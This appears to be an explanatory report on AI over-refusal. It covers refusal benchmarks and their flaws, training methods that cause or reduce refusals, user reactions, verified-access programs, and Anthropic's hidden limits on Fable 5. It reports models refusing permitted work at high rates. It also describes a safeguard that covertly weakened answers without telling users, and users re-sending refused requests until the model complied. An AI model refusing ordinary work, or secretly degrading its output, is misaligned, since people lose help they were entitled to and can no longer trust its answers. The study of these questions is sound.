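Researchers usually measure over-refusal with a benchmark, a set of test prompts that they send to many models to compare the results. The prompts include harmless requests that look harmful, such as "How do I kill a Python process?", which asks how to stop a program. A model that answered everything would get a perfect score on these, so most benchmarks also include harmful requests and report how many of those the model refuses.

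### Writing harmless prompts that look harmful

XSTest, the first over-refusal benchmark, dates from 2023 and has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones, according to *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026). It pairs safe prompts containing alarming words with unsafe counterparts, so a model has to judge each request by its intent (*CourtGuard*, 2026). *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) reported that Llama-3-70B already answered nearly all of XSTest's safe prompts properly.

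Cui and colleagues wanted harder prompts and far more of them, so they automated the writing.

1. A language model with few safety restrictions wrote 2,000 harmful requests in each of ten categories, such as "How to murder someone?"
2. The same model rewrote each one into five requests that ought to be harmless but that other models might still refuse. One asks how to make a realistic-looking prop knife for a play.
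3. GPT-4 Turbo, Llama-3-70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro judged the results, and the researchers kept the requests that a majority called safe. They also rescued some rejected requests after an unrestricted model had answered them harmlessly.

This produced 80,000 harmless prompts, to which the researchers added 600 harmful ones. They also picked out a hard subset of about 1,000 harmless prompts that at least three leading models had refused.

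Some of the "harmless" prompts are probably harmful. In a check against expert labels, the judges approved 96% of safe prompts but also 16% of harmful ones. If 10% of the rewritten prompts were still harmful, the share of harmful prompts in the finished set would be

(100 × 0.16) / (900 × 0.96 + 100 × 0.16) = 1.8%

About 1,450 of the 80,000 prompts (1.8%) are harmful, which is more prompts than the hard subset contains. The hard subset consists of prompts that models refused, and models are more likely to refuse harmful prompts, so its harmful share could be much higher than 1.8%. Some of the refusals it counts as over-refusal may therefore be correct.

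The results also depend on which models serve as judges. The researchers tried Claude 3 Opus as a judge but dropped it as too conservative. Claude models then ranked among the worst for over-refusal, based on labels from three competing models. Claude may well have refused too much, but those labels are not enough to determine what a model should refuse.

PHTest (2024) contains 3,269 harmless prompts, found by automatically searching for ones that a particular model refuses. FalseReject (2025) covers 44 safety categories and also supplies training data, as Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) note in *BioTIER*.

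Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Over-Refusal*, extended XSTest to 12 types of prompt, with 340 safe and 240 unsafe examples, and graded the answers by hand. DeepSeek-R1 fully or partly refused 3.9% of the safe prompts and Llama-3.3 refused 5.4%. Qwen2-VL, a model that also handles images, refused about 27%. (The paper's text gives 57.2%, but its results by type of prompt support the lower figure.) Qwen2-VL also refused the largest share of unsafe prompts, 91% compared with 81% for DeepSeek-R1.

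The worst result was for questions about the private details of fictional characters, such as Harry Potter's social security number. DeepSeek-Coder fully or partly refused 80% of these. But the graders counted a reply that the number is unknown as a partial refusal, even though that answer is true and complete.

The same researchers built a benchmark of conversations, called MS-XSB. It has 30 scenarios, such as a game or a translation exercise, each with 20 prompts that would often be harmful on their own but are harmless in context. Qwen2-VL refused about 70% of the time, while DeepSeek-R1 complied a little over 60% of the time. However, the models received the scenario's description only with the first prompt. After that, they received only the latest prompt and up to four of their own earlier answers. By the twentieth prompt, this input might no longer have shown that the prompt was part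 of a game, in which case refusing would have been reasonable.

### Scores for models from 2025 and 2026

*SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) compares models' scores on existing benchmarks with their scores on newly generated prompts. It bases the new harmless prompts on Wikipedia articles and the harmful ones on records of real incidents involving AI. Developers have since replaced the models in the table.

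| Model | Harmless prompts refused, existing tests | Harmless prompts refused, new test | Harmful prompts handled safely, new test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | 5.6% | 0.0% | 55.5% |
| Grok 4 | 11.7% | 0.4% | 68.6% |
| Claude 4.5 | 17.7% | 3.2% | 93.2% |
| GPT-5 | 12.1% | 7.2% | 96.9% |
| Claude 3.5 | 32.8% | 32.2% | 99.3% |

Claude 4.5 refused a tenth as many of the new harmless prompts as Claude 3.5, but it handled the harmful ones safely less often, by six percentage points. All 14 models in the main comparison refused fewer of the new harmless prompts than of the old ones. The models could not have memorised the new prompts, so those prompts were probably easier.

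In biology, over-refusal varies widely between models and between tests. Two benchmarks from 2026 covered many of the same models. For BioTIER, 15 experts wrote 144 prompts that models should answer and 398 that they should refuse to answer for the general public. Marshall and colleagues tested 52 models, and most answered more than 98% of the harmless prompts.

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 47 sets of three prompts. The prompts in each set give the same protein-design task, each with a different target. The benign target is an ordinary human protein, the borderline one comes from a dangerous germ such as the one that causes tuberculosis, and the dual-use one is a toxin or comes from a tightly regulated organism.

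| Model (May 2026) | BioTIER: harmless refused | BioTIER: harmful refused | RefusalBench: benign refused | RefusalBench: dual-use refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.7% | 96.4% | 32.3% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 21.3% | 95.5% | 76.6% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | about 2% or less | 67.2% | 57.9% | 87.7% |
| Grok 4.20 | 2–5% | 80.2% | 3.0% | 81.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | about 2% or less | under 30% | 91.5% | 95.3% |

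GPT-5.5 refused almost none of the harmless prompts in BioTIER and more than half of those in RefusalBench. The type of request probably explains much of the difference, since BioTIER's harmless prompts are mostly short and conceptual, while RefusalBench's prompts ask for detailed design plans. Refusal rates also varied by type of request within RefusalBench, where the four Claude models refused 10% of benign requests to predict a protein's structure and 84% of those to design an enzyme.

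Surprisingly, Kimi K2.6 refused nearly all the benign prompts in RefusalBench, even though it answered more than 70% of the dangerous prompts in BioTIER. The cause of the refusals may have been something other than caution, such as a filter in the service the researchers used to access the model.

A filter outside the model is also a likely cause of Claude's refusals. Weidener and colleagues found that 99.8% of the Claude models' refusals cited safety policy, which suggests that they were a few standard messages rather than judgements about each request. If a filter did produce them, these scores partly measure classifiers like those described earlier.

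On RefusalBench, refusals of benign prompts rose from 32.9% with Claude Opus 4.5 to 76.6% with Claude Opus 4.7. Both versions refused every dual-use prompt, so the extra caution had no benefit on this test. It may have helped against disguised requests, which RefusalBench was not designed to test.

Weidener and colleagues rank the models by the share of dual-use prompts refused minus the share of benign prompts refused. Grok 4.20 comes first with 0.79, ahead of Opus 4.5 with 0.67. This score gives both rates equal weight, but the order can reverse once the rates are weighted by how bad each error is and how common each kind of request is. If dual-use and benign requests were equally common, Opus 4.5 would do less total harm than Grok 4.20 whenever failing to refuse a dual-use request was more than about 1.6 times as bad as refusing a benign one. If only 1 request in 100 was dual-use, it would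 have to be about 160 times as bad. Whether models should refuse these dual-use prompts is also debatable, since the prompts still describe legitimate research.

### Whether safety requires over-refusal

Cui and colleagues tested 32 models, most of them now long out of date. On the hard subset, Claude 2.1 refused 99.8% of the harmless prompts, Claude 3 Opus 91.0% and GPT-4o 6.7%. The researchers selected these prompts in a way that inflated the rates, and Claude 2.1 refused 73% of the full set of 80,000.

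The researchers ranked the models by how many harmful prompts they refused, then by how many harmless ones they refused. The rank correlation between the two lists was 0.89, where 1 would mean identical order. The correlation is about 0.78 for the 14 newer models in Deniz and colleagues' main tables, ranked in the same way.

But a correlation across models doesn't show what would happen if a developer changed one model. A company that does little safety training will have a model that refuses few harmful or harmless prompts, and a company that trains heavily but crudely will have one that refuses many of both. These two models alone would create a correlation, even if better training could improve both on both measures.

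A rank correlation also doesn't measure the size of the differences between models. In Deniz and colleagues' new test, Phi-4 and Gemma-3-27B handled 86.7% and 85.5% of harmful prompts safely, but Phi-4 refused 10.8% of the harmless prompts and Gemma refused 0.3%.

Changing a single model's instructions gives better evidence of a trade-off. When Cui and colleagues added an instruction to be both helpful and safe, GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusal rate rose by about 35 percentage points on harmful prompts and about 55 points on harmless ones. Mistral Large's rose by about 20 points on harmful prompts and about 10 on harmless ones. Both models lost some helpfulness as they became safer, but Mistral Large lost much less relative to the safety it gained.

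Some models have since changed on one measure without changing much on the other. Marshall and colleagues tested four models in May 2026 and again on July 2.

| Model | Harmful prompts refused, May | Harmful prompts refused, July |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% |

Each model's score on harmless prompts changed by at most about two points. Gemini became much safer with almost no increase in over-refusal. Nearly all its refusals now came from the service around the model, whereas none had in May, so Google had probably added or strengthened a filter. GPT-5.5 and Grok answered more of the dangerous prompts but barely improved on the harmless ones, where they had little room to improve.

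So the trade-off is real for a given model and method, but its size varies widely. Gemini's improvement is also limited evidence, because BioTIER's harmless prompts are easy for most models. A stricter filter might have caused more over-refusal on the detailed design requests in RefusalBench.

### How training ties refusal to harmless words

Developers commonly teach a model to refuse by training it on harmful requests paired with refusals. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, argue that the model learns to associate refusal with everything in those requests, including the harmless parts, which they call "refusal triggers". A request for help making a fake testimonial video, for example, contains the harmless phrases "Can you help me" and "create a video".

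To test this, the researchers had GPT-4o remove only the harm from each harmful training request. A request for steps to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became one for steps to open it and retrieve documents "legally and securely". They then trained models to minimise

total error = α × (error on refusing harmful requests) + (1 − α) × (error on answering harmless ones)

and measured how often the models refused the cleaned-up requests. These are the results for a version of Llama 3 whose safety training had been undone.

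| Prompt | Before training | Trained only to refuse (α = 1) | Trained mostly to answer (α = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request with the harm removed | 3.6% | 100% | 71.4% |
| The same request, heavily reworded | 2.0% | 96.4% | 45.4% |

The model refused harmless requests more often the more closely they resembled the original harmful ones. This resembles the mechanism in the dialect studies, where classifiers learned to associate certain ordinary words with offence.

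The finding suggests remedying over-refusal by training the model to answer the cleaned-up requests. Xue and colleagues compared 248 such examples with about 22,000 ordinary questions and answers.

| Harmless examples used in training | Hard OR-Bench prompts refused | School maths problems refused | Harmful prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 16.8% | 0.0% | 85.7% |
| 22,000 ordinary examples | 99.9% | 95.8% | 1.4% |
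| 248 cleaned-up requests | 59.2% | 1.0% | 8.0% |

With the ordinary examples, the model refused almost everything, including 96% of school maths problems. With the cleaned-up requests, it refused far fewer harmless prompts but answered more harmful ones. The paper describes refusals as falling below their level before safety training, but its results for this model show them above that level on all five harmless tests. A company would not release a model that refused so many maths problems, so the experiment shows how over-refusal can arise but not how much of it arises this way in practice.

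The wording of the refusals also matters. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, split each refusal in a training set into a stock sentence, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", and the reason that followed. They trained four small models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 harmful requests, changing only the form of the refusals. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B.

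| Response to harmful requests in training | Safe XSTest prompts answered | Harmful prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal, then reason | 39% | 2% |
| Stock refusal only | 48% | 2% |
| Reason only | 71% | 6% |
| Reason that names the requested action | 80% | 5% |

After training on stock refusals and reasons, the model refused to explain how to blow up a balloon. After training on reasons alone, it explained how, but still warned against blowing up a house. Removing the stock refusals made the model slightly less safe, though on a second set of harmful prompts the rate of unsafe responses was 2% with or without them.

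Repeated wording seems to cause much of the over-refusal. When the researchers put "Thank you for asking!" in front of every reason, the model answered only 44% of the safe XSTest prompts, although the phrase has nothing to do with refusing. Using 15 different refusal sentences instead of one raised the figure from 39% to 55%. A fixed opening probably lets a few surface features of the request determine the response before the model has taken the rest into account.

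In another experiment, the researchers added the stock sentence only to the roughly 51 training examples that contained a chosen word. When the word was "shoot", the model answered 72% of harmless questions about shooting, such as where to shoot a good photo, compared with 88% when no example had the stock sentence. The result for "money" is weaker. Compliance fell from 60% to 36%, but it also fell to 42% when the chosen word was something else, and with 50 questions per word, that six-point gap is only three answers.

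In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained part of a model to represent 250 harmless but alarming prompts differently from 500 harmful ones before any refusal training began. They then gave the model standard safety training and compared it with one that had skipped the first stage.

| Model | OR-Bench prompts answered | PHTest prompts answered | Harmful prompts handled safely |
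|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 72% → 83% | 75% → 86% | 72% → 81% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34% → 71% | 80% → 91% | 95% → 94% |
| Llama-3-8B | 59% → 85% | 85% → 90% | 93% → 91% |

The smallest model improved on both kinds of prompt. The other two became much more willing to answer harmless prompts but scored one or two points lower on safety. Llama-3-8B also did worse on several tests of general knowledge, so some of the harm may be to abilities that an over-refusal benchmark doesn't measure. All three models also answered more of the safe XSTest prompts, but they had already seen those 250 alarming-sounding prompts in the extra stage.

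These experiments show that the 0.89 correlation is not fixed. But they used models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial ones. A developer that already trains on carefully chosen harmless requests would probably gain less.

### Judging the answer instead of the request

The training methods above all teach a model to sort requests into those it answers and those it refuses. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with "safe completions", which scores the model's answer instead, so the model can also give a general answer.

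Suppose 100 people send the same question about a dangerous chemical, and 99 of them have good reasons. Count the loss to each of the 99 from a refusal as 1, and the harm from giving the other person a full answer as H. Suppose also that a general overview gives the 99 people 60% of what they need and causes 5% of the harm. (These numbers are invented.)

| Response | Total loss |
|---|---|
| Full answer | H |
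| Refusal | 99 |
| General overview | 99 × 0.4 + 0.05 × H |

If the model can only answer or refuse, it should refuse when H is above 99. If it can also give an overview, that is the best choice when H is between about 42 and 1,190. At H = 500, the overview reduces the loss from 99 to about 65 without the model having to identify which of the 100 people is dangerous.

The gain from safe completions depends on whether the useful part of an answer can be separated from the dangerous part. An overview of chemical safety may satisfy a student but not a chemist who needs the exact steps. At H = 80 the overview is also better than a full answer, so the 99 people with good reasons would get less than under the simple choice. Safe completions can therefore replace some full answers, as well as some refusals, with partial help.

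Benchmarks score such answers differently. BioTIER counts an answer as a refusal if it gives general information in place of the requested detail. FalseReject, as described in *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron* (2026), counts safe partial compliance as a success. RefusalBench records partial compliance separately, and it made up 15.8% of all responses. A developer that adopted safe completions could therefore raise its score on one benchmark and lower it on another.

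### From benchmark scores to everyday use

A benchmark score measures how often a model refuses harmless prompts that look harmful, not how often it refuses ordinary requests. Cui and colleagues wrote such prompts because random samples of ordinary ones produced very few refusals. If a model refuses 30% of these prompts and 1 in 500 ordinary requests is similar, it would refuse only 0.06% of ordinary requests for this reason. For a toxicologist, half of whose requests look harmful, the rate would be 15%.

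Converting a benchmark score into an everyday over-refusal rate therefore requires knowing how often people send such requests, which varies by profession. Precision calculated on XSTest would also be a poor estimate of precision in use, because 44% of its prompts are harmful, far above any plausible share of real traffic.

Grading errors matter more as over-refusal rates fall. OR-Bench counted refusals in its full set by searching for typical phrases, and on a sample from GPT-3.5 Turbo this differed from GPT-4's grading by 2.4%. An error of that size hardly affects a comparison between refusal rates of 7% and 91%. But most models in BioTIER refuse less than 2% of the harmless prompts, so small grading errors could easily change their ranking. BioTIER's three grader models agreed on about 96% of the answers they graded.

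Public prompts also become less useful once developers train on them. New prompts avoid that problem but may be too easy. In Deniz and colleagues' comparison, nine of the 14 models answered more than 96% of the harmless new prompts. RefusalBench's detailed requests still reveal clear differences between models, though mainly on one kind of scientific work. For other professions, a useful test would start with real harmless requests that a model refused.

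## What people do when wrongly blocked, and how companies respond

People whose posts were removed or whose requests were refused can report errors that companies don't count. Researchers have surveyed them, collected their ratings of refusals and checked whether they keep using the product. Their reactions matter because companies have more reason to fix errors that harm them.

### Who reports losing posts

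Haimson, Delmonaco and colleagues (2021), in *Disproportionate Removals and Differing Content Moderation Experiences*, asked 909 American adults whether a social media site had taken down their content or account in the past year "for reasons you disagreed with". Of them, 29% had lost content and 12% had lost an account. The researchers oversampled transgender people, members of racial minorities and conservatives, so these percentages don't apply to Americans in general.

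| Group | Lost content | Lost an account |
|---|---|---|
| Transgender | 46% | 19% |
| Cisgender | 26% | 10% |
| Conservative | 34% | 21% |
| Moderate | 25% | 10% |
| Black | no significant difference from white | 16% |
| White | | 10% |

After adjustment for age, income, education and other traits, transgender people had about 3.2 times the odds of losing content and 4 times the odds of losing an account. Black participants had about 2.5 times the odds of white participants of losing an account.

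A second survey asked 207 people from the three groups to describe what they had lost. The table shows how many people in each group described each type of removal.

| What the site removed | Conservative (70 people) | Transgender (66) | Black (100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear misinformation | 20% | 3% | 3% |
| Posts about Covid-19 | 19% | 6% | 2% |
| Posts treated as "adult" that followed the rules | 3% | 21% | 8% |
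| Criticism of a dominant group, such as men | 1% | 15% | 7% |
| Posts about racism or racial justice | 1% | 6% | 11% |

All three groups reported more removals than others, but Haimson and colleagues concluded that many of the conservatives' posts had broken the rules. One conservative participant lost a post saying that he hated LGBT people, which he did not consider hate speech. One transgender participant lost a link to an educational blog about surgery, although Facebook's rules allow nudity in that context. If we only counted complaints, these two removals would look like the same kind of error.

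The survey relies on what participants remembered and reported. The researchers could not see the removed posts, so they used participants' descriptions to judge whether each one broke the rules. They also didn't measure how much people posted. If transgender people post more because they rely on online communities, they would lose more posts even at the same error rate. Volunteer moderators or administrators, rather than the platform, made about 23% of the removals, and the researchers couldn't separate software's mistakes from people's.

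The finding about conservatives has two further weaknesses. The researchers recruited additional conservatives partly because early results suggested that conservatives lost more content, and adding participants after looking at the data makes a chance result more likely to appear significant. The researchers also say they are all politically liberal, which could have affected how they classified the posts.

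Internal research at Facebook supports the finding on Black users' accounts. According to press reports that Haimson and colleagues cite, the company's researchers found in 2019 that a proposed automated system for Instagram was 50% more likely to disable Black users' accounts than white users'. Managers reportedly stopped the research.

### Changing words and opening backup accounts

People who expect another removal often change how they write. Haimson and colleagues cite reports of Black activists who used slang, emojis and altered hashtags to discuss racism on Facebook, and kept backup accounts in case they lost their main ones. Facebook removed a reply in which one activist, Carolyn Wysinger, criticised a racist post, and warned her of a harsher ban if she posted it again.

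These workarounds take effort, and they may make classifiers less accurate. Spammers and abusers also use coded spellings, so when ordinary users adopt them, such spellings become a less reliable sign of bad intent.

Platforms often give vague reasons for a removal, or none. Mayworm et al. describe how users form "folk theories" to explain unclear removals. Someone with a mistaken theory may avoid a word that had nothing to do with the decision, and others may stop posting about the subject. Haimson and colleagues cite earlier work in which people under pressure to conform hid stigmatised experiences, but their own survey did not count posts that people never wrote. Such posts would be very hard to detect from a platform's records, because there is no removal to appeal.

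### How people rate refusals

Users of AI models dislike refusals. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analysed nearly 50,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people send one prompt to two models and pick the better answer. Ordinary answers won 36% of the time, and many of the other votes were ties. Refusals on ethical grounds won 8% of the time, and only 4% when the other model gave an ordinary answer. Refusals for technical reasons, such as having no access to live data, won 16% of the time.

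In these votes, users favored justified refusals only slightly more often than unjustified ones. OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged the prompt in 30% of the ethical refusals. Those refusals won 11% of the time, compared with 7% for the rest. An unflagged prompt isn't necessarily harmless, but we would expect a much larger gap if users were mainly objecting to mistakes.

The wording of a refusal also affects ratings. Pasch found that longer refusals, and those that engaged with the subject of the request, were rated higher. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 480 people to imagine having a harmless or malicious motive, then showed them prewritten answers to questions that someone with either motive might ask. Participants liked full answers best, even when they were imagining a malicious motive. Their second choice was an answer with general information but no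 usable detail, which reduced negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal.

That preferred answer was deliberately vague and gave no sign that the chatbot was holding something back. Participants rated it immediately, before they could discover what was missing, so the result doesn't show that people would accept the practice if they knew about it.

Explaining a refusal raised users' satisfaction only when refusals were occasional, according to *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026). In the experiment, 599 people each rated 18 responses from a system that never, occasionally or often refused. They preferred false answers to refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the true ones. The refusals concerned missing or conflicting information rather than safety, but this preference is still a risk for any developer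 that trains a model on users' ratings, because the ratings can reward an answer that the user would have been better off without.

### Users who leave and users who try again

Ratings leave out people who quit without giving one. Chatbot Arena users also see a second answer beside the refusal, so a refusal inconveniences them less than it would someone using a single model.

Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, measured departures from records of real conversations. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same model may refuse a prompt once and answer a nearly identical one another time. Kireyev used this as a natural experiment and estimated

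effect of refusal = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | T = 1]

where T = 1 means that the model refused, Y(1) is whether the user sends another message after a refusal, and Y(0) is whether the same user would have sent one after an answer. Nobody can observe both outcomes for one person, so the method estimates Y(0) from similar conversations in which the model answered.

A simple comparison can badly overstate how much refusals cause people to leave, because people who send risky prompts tend to leave sooner whatever the model does. For the model Koala-13b, the gap was 21 percentage points before adjustment and 3 after, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

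Kireyev obtained precise estimates for 13 combinations of model and user group. In seven of them, a refusal reduced the chance that the user would send another message by about 3 to 17 percentage points, with the largest drop for the original GPT-4 of March 2023. In the other six, the effect was not distinguishable from zero.

Users who stay after a refusal may still be dissatisfied. In one group of GPT-3.5 users, 41% of the messages sent after a refusal were empty, which made the model try again and often produced the content it had just refused. Of the remaining messages, 78% repeated the request or pushed it further. Retrying works just as well when the refusal was correct as when it was a mistake.

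The data come from two research collections, whose users may be unusually persistent, and most of the models are old. Kireyev measured only whether someone sent another message in the same conversation, not whether they cancelled a subscription. The study also did not separate wrongful refusals from correct ones.

### Appeals, fallback and verified access

The remedies on platforms and in AI models work differently at almost every step.

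| Step | Removed post | Request blocked by Claude Fable |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Usually a message, sometimes with a strike | A notice that the model has changed |
| Quickest remedy | Post again, at the risk of a penalty | Accept the weaker model's answer, or edit and retry |
| Complaint | An appeal about that post | A feedback report |
| If the complaint succeeds | The platform restores the post | The company may adjust the filter for later requests |
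| Lasting permission | Seldom available | Verified access, for those who qualify |

Fallback is quick but can affect more than one request. According to Anthropic's help page, the conversation stays on the Opus model after a switch until the user changes it back. If they do, the flagged text may trigger another switch because it is still part of the conversation. Users can turn off automatic switching so that a block pauses the conversation and they choose what to do. If Opus also blocks the request, they can edit it or, for defensive security work, apply for verified access.

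In an appeal, the platform reviews whether it made a mistake about one post, whereas with verified access, the developer checks who the user is and changes how the system treats that person's future requests. This can help where a better classifier can't, because the same words can carry different risks depending on who sends them. Suppose that 1% of requests from the public for help with a certain software flaw are malicious, but only 1 in 100,000 from vetted security teams are (the numbers are invented). If answering a malicious request is 999 times as bad as blocking a legitimate one, the developer should block any request with more than a 0.1% chance of being malicious. The developer should then block the request from the public and answer the same request from a vetted team.

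OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, launched in February 2026, uses this approach. Verified users get more freedom but must still obey OpenAI's usage policies. OpenAI also offers an invitation-only tier with more capable or more permissive models.

Anthropic runs a Cyber Verification Program. An organisation applies once, describes its security work, verifies the applicant's identity and attests to its security controls. Its administrators then assign places to staff. Independent researchers can apply as individuals, but only for the "Defense" tier. For biology, Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives professionals access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with looser safeguards. Anthropic worked with the US government to develop access to Mythos's advanced biology abilities. The most capable version is available only to vetted organisations, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos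 5.2*.

These programmes leave several groups out:

- Independent security researchers can't get Anthropic's higher tiers, even if they do the same work as a company's staff.
- Some people use Claude through another company's product. In *Anthropic Cybersecurity Verification Program*, a thread on the support forum of the coding tool Cursor, a reply says that only enterprise teams can use the programme there.
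- Organisations that can't let Anthropic keep their data face extra limits. An earlier form, Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case*, excluded customers with zero data retention. Anthropic now admits those with an exemption for Fable or Mythos, for internal use, but otherwise requires retention so that it can watch for misuse.
- Scientists outside established laboratories may have trouble qualifying for support. To join a separate plan for researchers, Anthropic requires a principal investigator or equivalent at an academic or nonprofit institution. Even then, biologists and chemists on that plan get only Opus-class models.

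A student or hobbyist can appeal a removed post on the same terms as a large organisation, though perhaps with less chance of being heard. But verified access programmes favour people whose employer can vouch for them. That may be unavoidable if identity is the evidence that a request is safer, but it means the programmes will do least to correct over-refusal for people without credentials.

### Charging for blocked requests

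Customers who pay for each use can also lose money when a filter blocks them. Anthropic charges for requests blocked before the model produces any output if the block comes from its classifiers for biology, distillation or the development of advanced AI models. It doesn't charge for other blocks at that stage, including those for cybersecurity. If a filter cuts off an answer partway through, the customer pays for the input and the text produced so far. An answer from the fallback model costs extra, with a credit for part of the added processing.

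Anthropic says the charge is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, and that it chose the categories with the lowest false positive rates. Charging makes it more expensive to send thousands of variations of a dangerous request, but it would hardly deter a well-funded group that needed only a few dozen attempts.

The policy looks less fair if those rates leave out blocks that Anthropic intends, such as those on drug design. A chemist with a harmless question could then pay for a block that counts as correct, and pay again for the weaker model's answer. The sums are probably small for one person, but charging for blocks slightly weakens the company's financial incentive to fix such errors.

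### The hidden limits on Fable 5

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 on June 9, most of its safeguards notified users when they acted, but one made Fable's answers less effective without notifying the user. It acted when the system detected work on developing advanced AI models, such as building the infrastructure to train them. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that Anthropic had disclosed this safeguard in a paragraph of the 319-page system card and expected it to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

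AI researchers protested within hours. The open-model researcher Nathan Lambert called the hidden restriction "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, said it strengthened the argument that AI companies used safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. By the next day Anthropic had apologised and promised to replace the hidden restriction with the visible fallback it used for biology and cybersecurity.

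Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, quotes Anthropic's reason for hiding its safeguards. The company argued that visible safeguards take longer to make robust because people can probe them to find their limits, and that hidden ones can be narrower, with very few false positives. If that is right, making the safeguards visible meant accepting more false positives, and Anthropic did warn that users might see more while it refined the new classifiers. Willison welcomed the notice but wanted Anthropic to drop the restriction altogether.

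Social media users make similar complaints about shadowbanning, in which a platform shows someone's posts to far fewer people without removing the posts or telling the author. Haimson and colleagues cite a transgender disability advocate whose posts stopped appearing under the hashtags that connected the advocate with other people. Authors can't appeal a decision the platform hasn't disclosed, and surveys like Haimson's will miss shadowbans that nobody notices. Hibby Thach, a researcher quoted by the University of Michigan School of Information, says moderation is hard to study because its visibility depends on platforms' tools and moderators' choices.

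Hidden limits also make people doubt results that the limits didn't affect. A post may get few views because it is dull, and a model may give a poor answer because the question is hard. But once people know that a company secretly limits some posts or answers, they have reason to suspect it in every such case. A hidden limit on answers is probably harder to detect than the demotion of a post, since the post's author can at least see views fall.

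The protest suggests a limit to what developers can learn from Zheng's experiment. Participants liked vague answers that did not mention what was missing, but Fable's users objected strongly to a similar practice once they learned about it.

### Whether paying customers speed up corrections

A common argument predicts that AI developers will correct over-refusal faster than platforms corrected over-enforcement. It has four premises:

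1. A wrongly refused user is often a paying customer, while the author of a wrongly removed post usually pays nothing.
2. The refused customer can switch to a competitor.
3. The company notices the loss and connects it to the refusal.
4. The lost business matters more to the company than the misses it would risk by refusing less.

The claim about payment is broadly right, although many people use free versions of AI models. Some people who post on platforms also have leverage without paying, because their posts attract viewers advertisers want to reach. Most wrongly removed posts probably aren't theirs, since most of the videos YouTube removed in the spring of 2020 had hardly any views.

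Switching is also easier for AI users than for social media users, who leave an audience behind. Haimson and colleagues describe how conservatives moved to Parler and Gettr, but many quickly lost interest because of toxic posts and misinformation. For AI, *User preferences for large language model refusals* (Kireyev and Vitorino, 2025) used votes between pairs of models to estimate how refusals affect market shares. It found that stricter moderation by proprietary models let weaker open-source models compete for risky prompts. Because these estimates are based on votes, they don't show customers actually cancelling. Security workers may also have few alternatives, since OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict cyber work on their best models.

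Companies may not notice why customers leave. The cleanest test would be to answer risky requests for a random group of users and see whether more of them stayed, but that would mean deliberately giving some people dangerous answers. Kireyev's method avoids this and costs about $0.30 per 1,000 conversations, so companies could use it on their own records. It works poorly for the models that refuse most consistently, because they answer in too few similar conversations to allow a good comparison. For example, Llama-2-13b-chat refused 68% of risky prompts, and Kireyev could not precisely measure how its refusals affected whether users stayed.

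The last premise is the weakest, because the suspension of Fable 5 in June probably harmed Anthropic far more than complaints from a few thousand biologists would have. A company may therefore sensibly accept losing many customers to avoid another suspension.

The record of corrections gives the argument some support.

| Error | Time until the company acted |
|---|---|
| Facebook's spam filter blocks news, 2020 | About a day |
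| Fable 5's hidden limits | About a day to promise a change |
| Instagram's removal of the breast cancer post, 2020 | About two months |
| Fable 5's block on nearly all biology | 59 days |
| YouTube's reduced human review, 2020 | About six months to begin bringing back more reviewers |
| Fable's block on drug design | Still in place on Fable 5.2, five months after the first launch |
| Meta's heavy use of automated removal | Years, until January 2025 |

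The AI developers corrected their errors faster on average, but the list is short and the errors are of different kinds. Anthropic had always presented its biology filter as temporary. Facebook acted within a day when an obvious bug affected many people, even though none of them were paying customers. The slow corrections, at both AI developers and platforms, involved deliberate policies that the company thought were preventing harm.

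Political pressure also explains some of the changes. EFF, a digital rights group, had criticised automated moderation for more than a decade when Meta loosened its enforcement. According to a 2020 document that EFF cites, algorithms for detecting terrorist content in Arabic were wrong 77% of the time. Years of campaigning had won narrower changes, such as permission to post breastfeeding photographs. EFF had hoped for fewer mistaken removals of posts by LGBTQ people, political dissidents and sex workers, who had complained for years. But when Meta loosened its enforcement, it also changed its rules to allow more insults about gender and sexual orientation. EFF concluded that Meta was more interested in appeasing the incoming US administration than in free expression.

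A company has little financial reason to fix errors that affect few people. As an invented example, suppose chemists make up 0.5% of subscribers and a fifth of them leave because of wrongful refusals. The company loses 0.1% of its subscribers. If a different filter annoys half of all subscribers and only 1 in 50 of those leave, it loses 1%. Anthropic's corrections fit this pattern, since they helped students and patients before professional biologists. The hidden limits on Fable 5 are the clearest exception. They affected a tiny share of traffic, but those affected included prominent AI researchers who could attract press attention, and Anthropic had confidentially filed to go public about a week earlier.

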